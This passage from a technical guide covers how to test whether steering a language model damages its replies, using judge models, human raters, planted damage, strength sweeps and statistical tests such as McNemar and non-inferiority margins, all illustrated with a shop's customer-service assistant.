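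GPT-4o-mini's scores were unstable, with a variation between wordings of 92% for consistency with the source and 60% for fluency. Yang and colleagues' suite and *Mind the Performance Gap* also used it as the judge. Their instructions differed from the ones tested here, so this result doesn't show that their scores were unstable, but it is a reason to check. All seven judges are older than the best current models, and a newer judge may be steadier.

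More detailed instructions made most judges' dialogue ratings more stable, and asking the judge to reason before scoring often helped further. For GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness, variation fell from 28% to 10% with detailed instructions, and to 1% when reasoning was added. For GPT-4o-mini, though, adding reasoning made ratings on all five criteria less stable than detailed instructions alone did. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge is better because it explains itself. Choi and colleagues also did not examine whether the judges' explanations reflected how they reached their scores.

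The study also left out judges' known biases towards longer answers, towards answers in a certain position, and towards their own writing. The bias towards their own writing matters less for steering, since the same model writes both answers. Length bias matters a great deal for the shop because the steered reply is nearly always shorter. A judge biased towards long replies will favour the unsteered model in nearly every comparison, and randomising the order doesn't prevent this. The developer could sample several unsteered replies to each message and compare the steered reply with the shortest. Asking the judge about particular features also leaves less room for a general preference for length.

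### When to use human raters

The developer first needs people to check the judge on the shop's own task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) shows how much a judge's agreement with people can vary between tasks. Three raters scored participants' work with the same instructions as the judge, without knowing its scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' average was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for an outreach task and 0.156 for building acronyms. A developer who had checked the judge only on image generation would have trusted it far too much on the other two tasks.

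This check should use answers from both the unsteered model and the model steered at the strength the shop intends to use. It should also include answers in which the judge found no fault. If people review only the answers the judge marked down, they will correct its false alarms but never find the omissions it missed.

People remain the better standard for tone, because what matters is how customers will react. Raters can still disagree, however. The 15 raters in *From Geometry to Behavior* had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.637, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The developer should therefore use several raters for tone and report how much they differ, since a reply that half of them find rude is a problem even if the average rating looks acceptable.

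The required points and the policy are the standard for completeness and faithfulness. A tired human checker can miss a dropped condition as easily as a judge can, so two people should score the same answers independently and settle their disagreements by going back to the policy. They should focus on serious mistakes, such as a missing return code or wrong advice about putting metal in a microwave, and on answers where the judge's verdict changes when its instructions are reworded.

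## Checking that a measure responds to damage before relying on it

Suppose the shop's developer switches on the conciseness vector and every score stays level. The steering may have done no harm, or the measures may have missed it. Naumann, Hartig and Hochweber (2017) describe the same problem in school testing in *Absolute and Relative Measures of Instructional Sensitivity*. When students' answers don't change after a course, it may be unclear whether the teaching had no effect or the test failed to detect it. The developer can test the measures beforehand by making answers worse on purpose and checking that the scores fall.

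A measure's responsiveness is how well it registers a real change, relative to its noise. A test with an excellent record of comparing models can still have low responsiveness.

### Ranking models and registering change in one model

In *A methodological framework for assessing health indices*, Kirshner and Guyatt (1985) separated three uses of a health questionnaire: telling patients apart, predicting an outcome, and evaluating change over time. They argued that the requirements for these uses often conflict, starting with which questions to include.

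Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, explains that under this framework a questionnaire meant only for telling people apart doesn't have to respond to change. For example, asking patients waiting for a knee operation "Have you had knee trouble for over ten years?" separates them, but no operation will change the answer. If they all answer no to "Can you run for a bus?", that question is useless for ranking them, but it could register a successful operation very well.

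Researchers built most language model benchmarks to compare models. Guyatt, Kirshner and Jaeschke describe both comparing subjects and detecting change in one subject as a matter of signal and noise. A benchmark can do the first well and the second badly. Suppose models' true scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random error in one run has a standard deviation of 3. The reliability is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92, which is excellent for ranking. Now suppose steering lowers one model's true score by 2 points. The difference between a steered and an unsteered run has a random error with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is twice the size of the loss. The benchmark ranks models reliably only because their true scores differ so much, and those differences don't help it detect a change in one model.

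*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) documented the reverse case, in which tasks that show a clear effect are poor at ranking people. In one task, 40 students saw a large letter made of small ones, such as an H built from S's, and had to identify either the large letter or the small ones. They were faster with the large letter, by a similar average amount in each of two sessions three weeks apart. But the size of a student's difference in one session did not reliably predict its size in the other, and the estimated reliability was zero. Variation between people raises reliability, but it adds noise to a test of whether the average effect differs from zero.

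A test can show a repeatable effect and also measure individual differences reliably. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. The resulting slowdown is among the most repeatable effects in psychology, and its reliability was a respectable 0.60 and 0.66 in two groups. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials. Steering also raises the opposite worry, that a test may rank well but register change badly. Hedge and colleagues discuss that case only briefly, noting that personality questionnaires are designed to stay stable when circumstances change, which may make them poor at registering an experiment's effects. They conclude that researchers have to check each measure for each purpose, and this applies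 to benchmarks too.

### What school tests register

Education researchers have more direct evidence, because governments often judge teaching by tests that were built to rank students. Popham (2007), in *Accountability Tests' Instructional Insensitivity*, compared such tests to a thermometer unaffected by heat. These tests have to spread students out, so test writers favour items of middling difficulty. Popham argued that many of these items depend on family background, which differs widely between students and which teaching doesn't change. A school could then teach much better without its scores changing much.

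His article is an opinion piece without data, and he draws the line between the two kinds of test too sharply. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, contrast norm-referenced tests, which compare students with each other, with criterion-referenced tests, which compare each student's performance with a fixed standard. They add that a well-designed test can serve both purposes.

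Experiments support the idea that a test's content determines what it detects. In *On the evaluation of systemic science education reform* (2002), Ruiz-Primo, Shavelson and colleagues gave students tests that varied in how closely they matched the science units the students had just studied. Students improved more on tests that paralleled a unit's content and activities than on tests of the same skills on different topics. In *Developing and evaluating instructionally sensitive assessments in science* (2012), Ruiz-Primo, Li and colleagues wrote items that matched a life-science unit to planned degrees, and 125 students in seven classrooms gained more on the closer items. By this reasoning, questions about returns should detect damage to the shop's assistant better than questions about thyroid surgery.

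Naumann and colleagues describe a simple index of how much an item responds to teaching: the share of students who answer it correctly afterward, minus the share before. An item that goes from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.2. If the average item on the test also rose by 0.2, the item responded no more than the rest. The developer can likewise compare the share of correct answers with steering off and on, running each item several times. Students also mature between the two tests, so researchers need an untaught group for comparison. A model's sampled answers vary from run to run, so the developer likewise needs a second unsteered run to show how much scores change without steering.

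A measure that closely matches an intervention can exaggerate its effect. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed 54 effects from 32 educational trials. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers had written than on tests developed independently. Closely matched tests may be better at detecting real effects, but they may also exaggerate them, since an author can write items around the exact words used in the teaching. In one trial they cite, leaving out a single item cut the effect by 40%. If the shop's measure of completeness depends mostly on the return code, a large drop shows that the code is missing but is weak evidence of a loss of completeness in general.

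### The standardized response mean

To compare measures with different scales, medical researchers often use the standardized response mean:

SRM = mean change / standard deviation of the changes

Suppose the developer scores replies to the same 100 messages with and without steering. Completeness falls by 0.10 on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.20, so the SRM is −0.5. A judge's overall rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, falls by 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 1.50, so its SRM is −0.2. The completeness score shows the change more clearly, even though the rating fell by more points. Multiplying each SRM by the square root of the number of messages gives the t statistic of a paired t-test, here −5 for completeness and −2 for the rating.

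Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the scores before treatment. In a steering comparison, that standard deviation would include differences in difficulty between messages, which cancel when the developer compares two replies to the same message.

A large SRM means that a change is easy to detect, but the change may still be minor. If steering removes the return code from 5% of replies and leaves the others alone, the share with a code falls by 0.05, the standard deviation of the change is 0.22 and the SRM is only −0.23. If steering instead makes every reply slightly more curt by nearly the same amount, the SRM for tone could be very large, even though the missing codes would do customers more harm.

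Responsiveness is hard to predict from reliability. Puhan, Bryant and colleagues (2005), in *Internal consistency reliability is a poor predictor of responsiveness*, used data from 516 patients with lung disease or knee injuries who filled in questionnaires before and after treatment. They measured responsiveness with the standardized response mean (SRM), the average change in a score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Across 79 scores, internal consistency (how closely a questionnaire's items agree with each other) had a correlation of 0.10 with the SRM and explained about 1% of its variation. Also accounting for whether the questionnaire was about general health or the patient's own disease raised this to 37%, with the disease-specific ones responding more. In one group of lung patients, general questions about bodily pain had higher internal consistency than questions about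 breathlessness in activities each patient had chosen (0.93 versus 0.78), but a lower SRM (0.29 versus 1.16).

In *Responsiveness*, Lindeboom, Sprangers and Zwinderman (2005) removed items one at a time from three questionnaires and found that reliability and responsiveness fell together. Puhan and colleagues object in reply that removing items adds noise to both, so the two would fall together even if they were otherwise unrelated. The results are compatible, because adding good items to a test usually makes it more responsive, but a tester can't use reliability to choose between two different tests.

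The comparison of pain and breathlessness has a weakness, though, because breathing exercises may have done little for the patients' pain, in which case the pain scores should have stayed level. An SRM combines the responsiveness of the measure with the size of the true change, and medical researchers disagree about whether the two can be separated. Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, argued that if the same patients answer two questionnaires before and after the same treatment, any difference between the SRMs must come from the questionnaires. The COSMIN group, which sets standards for health measures and was the target of his criticism, replied in the same article that the larger SRM may exaggerate the change. For example, if researchers expect a moderate effect and three questionnaires give effect sizes of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15, the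 one with 0.40 is probably the most accurate.

COSMIN's objection matters a great deal for the shop because steering with a conciseness vector shortens nearly every reply. A judge model that marks down every short reply would therefore have a larger SRM than any other measure of damage from that vector, and a developer who chose measures by SRM alone would choose that judge. To avoid this, the developer must know how large the true damage is. Doctors can rarely arrange this with patients, but a developer can do it by editing text.

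### Planting known damage

Lin applies a strict definition of validity to language models, under which a score measures an attribute only if changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A developer can test this directly by taking good replies, checked against the policy, and damaging copies of them by increasing amounts.

| Dose | Completeness | Faithfulness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Delete when the refund arrives | Add that the shop will email when the parcel arrives | Delete "I'm sorry about this" |
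| Medium | Delete the return code | Add that customers must use the original box | Also delete the remark that this is the second broken kettle |
| Large | Delete the return code and the deadline | Add that the shop refunds delivery on unwanted items | Also add "As our policy clearly states" |

The share of spoiled replies is another kind of dose, and often the more useful one, since steering may ruin a few replies and leave the rest intact. The developer could take 200 good replies, delete the return code from 2% of them, and test whether the average score falls by more than chance would explain. Repeating this 20 times with different replies shows how often the measure would catch a loss of that size. The developer then does the same at 5%, 10% and 20%. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

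| Replies without the code | Times the checklist score clearly fell | Times the judge's overall rating clearly fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 2% | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 5% | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 10% | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 20% | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

If the developer has decided in advance that a measure must detect the damage in 16 of 20 repeats, the smallest dose detected is 5% for the checklist and 20% for the overall rating. An unchanged checklist score is therefore good evidence that steering hasn't removed the code from more than about one reply in twenty. A developer who used only the overall rating would probably not notice if one customer in ten were posting a parcel that can't be identified.

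The 0% row shows a measure's false alarm rate. A tester also needs harmless edits, because deleting the return code makes a reply shorter as well as worse. If the judge's rating falls just as far when someone deletes an unnecessary sentence of the same length, the judge is responding to length. For the same reason, the tester should compare an added false claim with an added true one. The scorer shouldn't be told which copies are spoiled.

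Pope and colleagues ran this kind of check with known personas, but the changes they tested were obvious. The graded doses matter because they show the shop the smallest dose the measure can detect.

### Why planted damage may be easier to find

Testing a judge on replies that were edited to plant damage can make it look more responsive to steering damage than it is, because an edit often leaves a visible gap. For example, if someone deletes the sentence giving the return code from a reply about returning a parcel, the next sentence may still begin "Once you've written it on the parcel". A judge may notice that gap without knowing that the code is required. A steered model that omits the code writes a smooth reply without this clue.

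Steering can also cause several faults in the same reply, such as a dropped condition, a weakened hedge and a missing apology, and the judge may react to the combination differently than to any single fault. The damage may be concentrated in replies to certain messages, such as those from angry customers, whereas random planting spreads it evenly. The developer also can't plant kinds of damage that no one has thought of.

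To get more natural specimens, the developer can use real failures from the shop's records, or have the unsteered model rewrite its reply without the code and check by hand that only the code is gone. The developer can also have two people look for missing codes in 100 steered replies and compare their findings with the judge's. This check uses real damage, but at a low steering strength there may be too few cases to learn much.

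If the developer keeps adjusting the judge's instructions until it catches every planted fault, the judge may end up catching only those faults, the same problem as with the overly close tests in the education studies. It helps to reserve one or two kinds of damage for a final check and not use them when adjusting the instructions.

Editing replies tests only the scoring. It can't show whether the prompts would make a steered model go wrong, and it can't be used on a logit-scored test, which has no reply to edit. Checking the prompts or a logit-scored test requires changing the model.

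### Sweeping the steering strength

In a strength sweep, the developer runs the whole test at several steering strengths, from zero up to one where the replies are obviously bad. A measure that stays level even at the highest strength can't be trusted to detect damage at lower ones. For the other measures, the sweep shows the lowest strength at which each clearly changes.

The sweep needs two controls. One is an unchanged rerun, in which the unsteered model answers everything again with fresh random sampling, to show how much scores move when nothing has happened. The other is a random direction: a vector of the same length as the steering vector, added at the same layer and tokens, but pointing nowhere in particular. These invented SRMs show how the developer might read the results:

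| Strength | Knowledge test, conciseness vector | Completeness, conciseness vector | Completeness, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rerun) | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.40 | −1.50 | −0.45 |

Completeness falls clearly at a steering strength of 1, where steering in a random direction has no effect, so the loss comes from the direction of the conciseness vector. The knowledge test score doesn't change until the strength reaches 4. At that strength, even steering in a random direction harms the replies, so part of the damage probably comes from the strength of the steering.

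A single random vector may be unusually harmful or harmless, so the developer should average over several. Even then, the comparison tends to make random vectors look less harmful. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction the model uses, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. It may do little because the later layers make little use of it. A vector of the same length for an unrelated trait is a stricter control. For prompt steering, an irrelevant instruction of the same length can replace the random vector.

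In a sweep, nobody knows how much damage each steering strength does. The developer assumes that more strength means more damage, but some low strengths raised the MMLU scores of Yang and colleagues' smaller model. The measure that moves first also isn't always the best. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries towards simpler wording, the overlap score BERTScore fell at a strength where a judge found the facts almost unchanged. Planted damage and a sweep complement each other, because planted damage has a known size but may look less natural than the damage a sweep produces.

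### Items near the limit of the model's ability

The choice of items also affects responsiveness. Item response theory, which Choi and colleagues used to study judges, shows why, this time with the language model in the student's place. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply success rises with ability. To find the effect of a small loss of ability, write u for exp[−a(θ − b)], so that P = 1/(1 + u). The rate at which P changes with θ is then au/(1 + u)². Since u/(1 + u) equals 1 − P, this is aP(1 − P), and a small change in ability changes the chance of success by about

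ΔP ≈ a · P(1 − P) · Δθ

Items the model gets right about half the time respond most, because P(1 − P) is greatest when P is 0.5. If discrimination is 1.5 and ability falls by 0.2, the change in P on an item with P = 0.95 is 1.5 × 0.0475 × (−0.2), or about −0.014. On an item with P = 0.5, it is 1.5 × 0.25 × (−0.2), or −0.075, more than five times as much. Items that are much too hard for the model respond as weakly as very easy ones, and lucky guesses on multiple-choice items weaken the response further.

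Harder items are also noisier. The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.5 at P = 0.5 and 0.22 at P = 0.95, so the harder item's advantage relative to noise is a factor of about 2.3. A tester still needs roughly five easy items to get as much information as from one item near the limit.

Which items these are depends on the model. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a version of this formula to 114 models, from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems. A benchmark that distinguishes all of these models needs items of every difficulty, so only some will be near the limit of the model being steered. The developer can find those items by having the unsteered model answer each item ten times and keeping the ones it gets right three to seven times. The comparison between the steered and unsteered model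 should use fresh answers, because some items will have landed in that range by luck.

### When damage lies outside the measured ability

The derivation assumes that steering lowers θ, the ability that separates stronger models from weaker ones on the test. If a conciseness vector makes the assistant leave out return codes, the assistant's θ on a knowledge test may not change, and an item with P = 0.5 would then be no better at detecting the damage than one with P = 0.95. Popham argues that a similar assumption fails for school tests, because family background separates the students while teaching changes something else.

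Land and Bikel's results suggest that a single ability is only an approximation for language models too. They scaled θ so that the models had a standard deviation of 1, then estimated each model's ability separately on different groups of items. The six reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers by preference, did better on preference comparisons than on factual questions. Their ability on particular groups typically differed from their own average by 0.2 to 0.5. Differences of this size matter because the loss in the worked example was 0.2.

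An item that is useless for ranking models can still be worth keeping to detect damage. In the same study, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, about 8% of the total, before fitting the formula because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. That was reasonable, since such items don't show which model is better. But every unsteered model could easily pass an item like "does the reply include the return code?" while a steered one fails it. The shop's developer should choose knowledge and reasoning items near the model's limit, but keep items that test the critical points of the policy, however easy they are.

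Wrong answer keys can also hide damage. Land and Bikel flagged 874 items on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the official answer, and 81% of these items were mislabelled or had no single best answer. A model that steering has made worse may score higher on such items.

### Long tasks as magnifiers

Small drops in the success rate per step compound over long tasks, as they do in written reasoning. If the steps are independent and the model never repairs a mistake, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ, where p is its success rate per step. The table shows what happens when steering lowers p from 0.99 to 0.98.

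| Steps | Tasks completed, unsteered | Tasks completed, steered | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 |

The difference between the steered and unsteered models is largest at about 69 steps, where the unsteered model succeeds half the time. It shrinks on longer tasks because both models nearly always fail. As with single items, longer tasks are better at detecting damage only up to the limit of the model's ability.

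Long tasks magnify the per-step difference, but checking only their outcomes gives less information than marking every step would. With 100 tasks of 69 steps for each version, the difference in completed tasks is about 3.8 times its standard error. If all 6,900 steps were marked separately, the one-point difference per step would be about 4.8 times its standard error. Long tasks are useful because a tester often can't mark every step but can easily check the outcome, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests or a customer received the right refund.

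If the model repairs 80% of its mistakes with or without steering, it completes a 100-step task 82% of the time without steering and 67% with it, a gap of 15 points instead of 23. Steering could also reduce the model's ability to repair mistakes. If mistakes stay at 1% per step but the share repaired falls from 90% to 70%, success on 100 steps drops from 90% to 74%, although no test of single steps would show any loss. A conciseness vector might have this effect on a model that writes out its checks, because shorter outputs leave less room for them.

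Mistakes may also cluster instead of being independent. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on half of the tasks, and on the other half it makes them at 2% per step without steering and 4% with it. The averages are still 1% and 2%, but success on 100 steps falls only from 57% to 51%, a gap of 6 points compared with 23 without clustering.

A developer can test these assumptions by running tasks of several lengths. If mistakes are independent and permanent, the logarithm of the success rate falls linearly with the number of steps. A curve that flattens suggests that mistakes cluster or that the model corrects some of them. A developer can also check this directly by reading a sample of failed and successful runs, with and without steering, and noting whether the model later corrected each mistake.

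There is little evidence on how steered models perform on long tasks. The activation-steering results discussed so far come from single answers and conversations of at most ten turns. Claude Code does carry out long programming tasks, and its length limit was a form of prompt steering. The only reported loss from that limit was 3%, much smaller than the gaps in the table, but Anthropic didn't disclose how many steps the tasks had or how often the model repaired its own mistakes.

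## Choosing the number of items and the statistical test

A loss of around 3%, like the one Anthropic reported, is easy to mistake for noise on a small test. Before running the comparison, a tester should work out how many items are needed to distinguish a loss of that size from noise. That number depends partly on how the tester compares the scores.

### Comparing the two versions item by item

The steered model and the unsteered baseline should answer the same items, so that neither gets an easier set, and the tester should compare their scores item by item. Treating the two averages as if they came from separate tests loses most of the benefit of using the same items.

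*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for items marked right or wrong. The tester sorts the items into a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented.

| | Unsteered model right | Unsteered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model right | 640 | 40 |
| Steered model wrong | 60 | 260 |

The unsteered model gets 700 of the 1,000 items right and the steered model 680, a loss of two points. The 900 items on which the versions agree don't help to show which is better. The other 100 are flips, meaning items scored differently for the two versions. If b is the number of items that steering lost and c the number it gained, then

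loss = (b − c)/N = (60 − 40)/1,000 = 0.02

If steering made the model neither better nor worse, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of at least 60 losses in 100 flips would then be 0.028. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester concludes that steering did damage. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is exact because it uses binomial probabilities without approximation, and one-sided because only an excess of losses counts as evidence of damage. A tester who treated the two scores as independent would get a probability of 0.17 from the same data and miss the damage.

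The exact test is slightly too cautious, especially with few flips. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. Here it gives a p-value of 0.023.

### Results on compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on compressed models, not steered ones. Their main examples were quantized models, which store or process numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 items for Llama 3.1 8B, and five of those benchmarks with 20,282 items for Llama 3.3 70B.

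| Change to the model | Loss (points) | Flip rate | p-value, all items pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, run again unchanged | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8B, different hardware | −0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention and its cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention and its cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

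The paper's claim that the test can detect a drop of 0.3% comes from the last row, which had 453 losses and 395 gains. The evidence for this drop is much weaker than for the two above it, because its p-value of 0.025 is unremarkable given that the researchers tested 13 compressed versions. Another of their tests, which combined the results of the separate benchmarks, gave a p-value of 0.076.

The same arithmetic applies to steering, but the flip rates may differ. Rounding disturbs a model's calculations in many small, unrelated ways, whereas a steering vector pushes activations in one direction and may harm some kinds of item much more than others. The developer should therefore measure the steered model's flip rate in a small pilot.

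### Counting flips instead of losses

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) earlier proposed judging compressed models by the flip rate itself. Accuracy usually stayed within two points of the original's, while up to 13.6% of items flipped.

Losses and gains nearly balance because wrong answers change more easily than correct ones. When a model answers wrongly, its chosen option usually scores only slightly higher than the next one, so a small disturbance can change the choice. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Enough of the wrong answers became correct to offset most of the losses.

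Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so flips are a warning even when accuracy is unchanged. They had GPT-4 score written answers on MT-Bench. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression method. Among the larger models, those with more flips tended to lose more points. This is some evidence that written answers can get worse while knowledge scores barely change.

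Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur when nothing has really changed. Rerunning the same model flipped 331 items, because tiny rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. All but three were on a mathematics benchmark for which the model writes out solutions. Changes of hardware or software that should make no difference flipped up to 2.8% of items. Two of the 8B models in the table also had similar flip rates, although one had no loss (8.7% flips) and the other had a clear loss (9.0%).

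The flip rate shows how much the answers changed, and the balance between b and c shows whether they got worse. A tester should report the flip rate, b and c. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals and found 145 in which both models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models still got different items right. If steering produces many more flips than a rerun does, the developer should read the flipped items, because better trivia answers don't help customers who get wrong advice about microwaves.

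### How many items are enough

The flip rate also determines the size of the test. Give each item a value of 1 if steering lost it, −1 if steering gained it and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the loss, δ. Their squares are 1 for every flip and 0 for everything else, so the variance is p − δ², where p is the flip rate. For small losses this is almost exactly p. The standard error of the average over N items is therefore √(p/N), and the loss divided by its standard error is

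signal = √(N/p) · δ

With a 5% error rate, the tester reports damage when the observed signal is above 1.645. Chance moves the observed signal around the true one with a standard deviation of about 1. For it to land above 1.645 in 80% of tests (80% power), the true signal has to be 0.842 higher, or 2.487. Solving for N gives

N = 2.487² · p/δ² ≈ 6.18 · p/δ²

The tester needs about 6,200 items to detect a loss of one point (δ = 0.01) when the flip rate p is 10%. If the tester ignored the pairing, they would need about 31,000 items, because p would be replaced by the sum of the two scores' variances, which is 0.25 + 0.25 at 50% accuracy.

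| Loss to detect | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 0.5 points | 12,400 | 24,700 | 49,500 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many items. At a flip rate of 10%, a study with 171 or 200 questions, like some of the steering studies above, can reliably detect only losses of about six points or more. By the same formula, if the 70B model's true loss was 0.29 points, the test that produced the 0.3% result had only about a 64% chance of detecting it.

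For graded scores, the variance of the item-by-item changes takes the place of p. Suppose the shop expects the conciseness vector to lower completeness by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between messages. Then N = 6.18 × 0.25²/0.05², or about 155 messages. (The standardized response mean is 0.2 in this example, and N is 6.18 divided by its square.)

The difference between 155 and 6,200 items comes mostly from the size of the loss. Detecting a five-point loss of accuracy at a 10% flip rate would take only about 250 items. Completeness takes fewer items to test because a conciseness vector probably harms it much more than it harms knowledge.

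A graded score needs a different test because its changes vary in size. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. If steering had no effect, each message's change would be as likely to be positive as negative, so a program assigns the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average loss is at least as large as the observed one. The tester shouldn't convert graded scores to passes and fails just to use McNemar's test. In one of Kübler and colleagues' comparisons, the p-value was 0.0014 with graded scores but 0.047 after a cut-off at 0.5 was applied.

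### Dropping items that are unlikely to flip

Removing items on which the versions agree saves money without weakening the test, because those items don't affect it. If the tester could keep only the flips, N would shrink to Np, the loss would grow to δ/p and the flip rate would become 1. The signal would be √(Np) · δ/p = √(N/p) · δ, the same as before.

The tester can guess in advance which items will flip. Kübler and colleagues ran an uncompressed model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers. It got 5,604 questions either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping these questions removed almost half the test but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by 8-bit attention.

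This worked because compression acts much like random noise, but steering may act differently. An unsteered assistant that always includes the return code would pass that item in all ten runs, so this method would drop the item even though a conciseness vector is likely to make the assistant fail it. Choosing items that flipped under an earlier steering vector has a similar risk. The items that flipped under a warmth vector may be questions where customers state a mistaken belief, while a conciseness vector may damage answers to other questions.

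*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small sets of items chosen from a whole benchmark predicted which of two models would do better on fresh questions almost as well as on the original ones. The paper did not test new interventions, so it offers only limited reassurance about using a trimmed test on steered models. A team could drop stable items from its knowledge test while comparing many steering strengths, then run the full set at the strength it chooses. It also needs the full set to report the size of a loss, because dropping stable items makes the loss look larger.

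### Why a non-significant loss doesn't show safety

Almost any damage is non-significant if the test is small enough, so a non-significant result does not show that steering is safe. Suppose that, on a 200-item test, steering makes the model fail 12 items it had passed and pass 8 it had failed. The loss of two points is not significant (one-sided p = 0.25). But the standard error is about 2.23 points, so the data are also compatible with a loss of up to 2 + 1.645 × 2.23, or about 5.7 points.

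To show that steering is acceptable, the developer needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept, fixed before the test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the logic for comparing a new model with a reference. The starting assumption is that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out. In practice, the developer checks whether the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the loss is below the margin. This keeps the chance of wrongly passing an unacceptable loss at 5%. With a margin of two points, the results might look like this:

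| Estimated loss | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | Acceptable |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Some damage, but acceptable |
| 1.0 | −2.0 to 4.0 | Undecided |
| 3.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | Unacceptable |

An ordinary significance test would give the same result for the first and third rows. It would also flag the second, although the developer had decided to tolerate a loss of that size.

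The same formula gives the number of items, with δ replaced by the distance between the margin and the true loss. With a two-point margin and a 10% flip rate, the test requires about 1,500 items if steering does no harm. If the true loss is one point, that distance shrinks to one point and the test requires about 6,200 items.

Singh used flip rates from published comparisons to calculate how many items each benchmark needs. With a two-point margin, MMLU typically needs 2,164 items and GPQA, a much harder science test, needs only 749, because fewer GPQA items flip. These counts give 80% power for a one-sided non-inferiority test. Singh presents them for an equivalence test, but they give only about 60% power for that, because it must also rule out gains larger than the margin.

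The margin should depend on how much harm a loss in capability would do. If the assistant handles 1,000 returns a week, a one-point margin on the return code means accepting up to ten more parcels a week that the warehouse can't identify. Because this fault is serious, the developer may prefer to limit the total number of failures rather than the increase. If all 300 steered replies to different return questions include the code, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of replies to such questions omit it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

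A margin means little if researchers choose it after seeing the results, because they can always pick one wide enough for the result to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call outside tools, used a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, and it labels this analysis exploratory. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a margin stated in advance.

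Failing a non-inferiority test isn't evidence of harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested software agents on 15 tasks with a margin of 0.10, and four of six versions failed only because their intervals were too wide. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested whether sentiment steering reduced accuracy more in compressed models than in uncompressed ones. For 8-bit models, the difference was −1.0 point, with an interval from −2.6 to 0.7, and they called it equivalent. For 4-bit models, it was −1.7 points, but the interval ran from −6.7 to 3.3, so they called it inconclusive.

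A steered model will pass any margin on a measure that can't respond to the steering. Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength when they steered only the last token, but it fell from 80% to 36% when they steered every token. They switched to written mathematics problems for their main test.

### Repeated runs and related items

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which is the variation between runs of the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of typical models can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the models' results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs of each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

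With K runs of each message, the variance of the average change is

(V_messages + V_runs/K)/N

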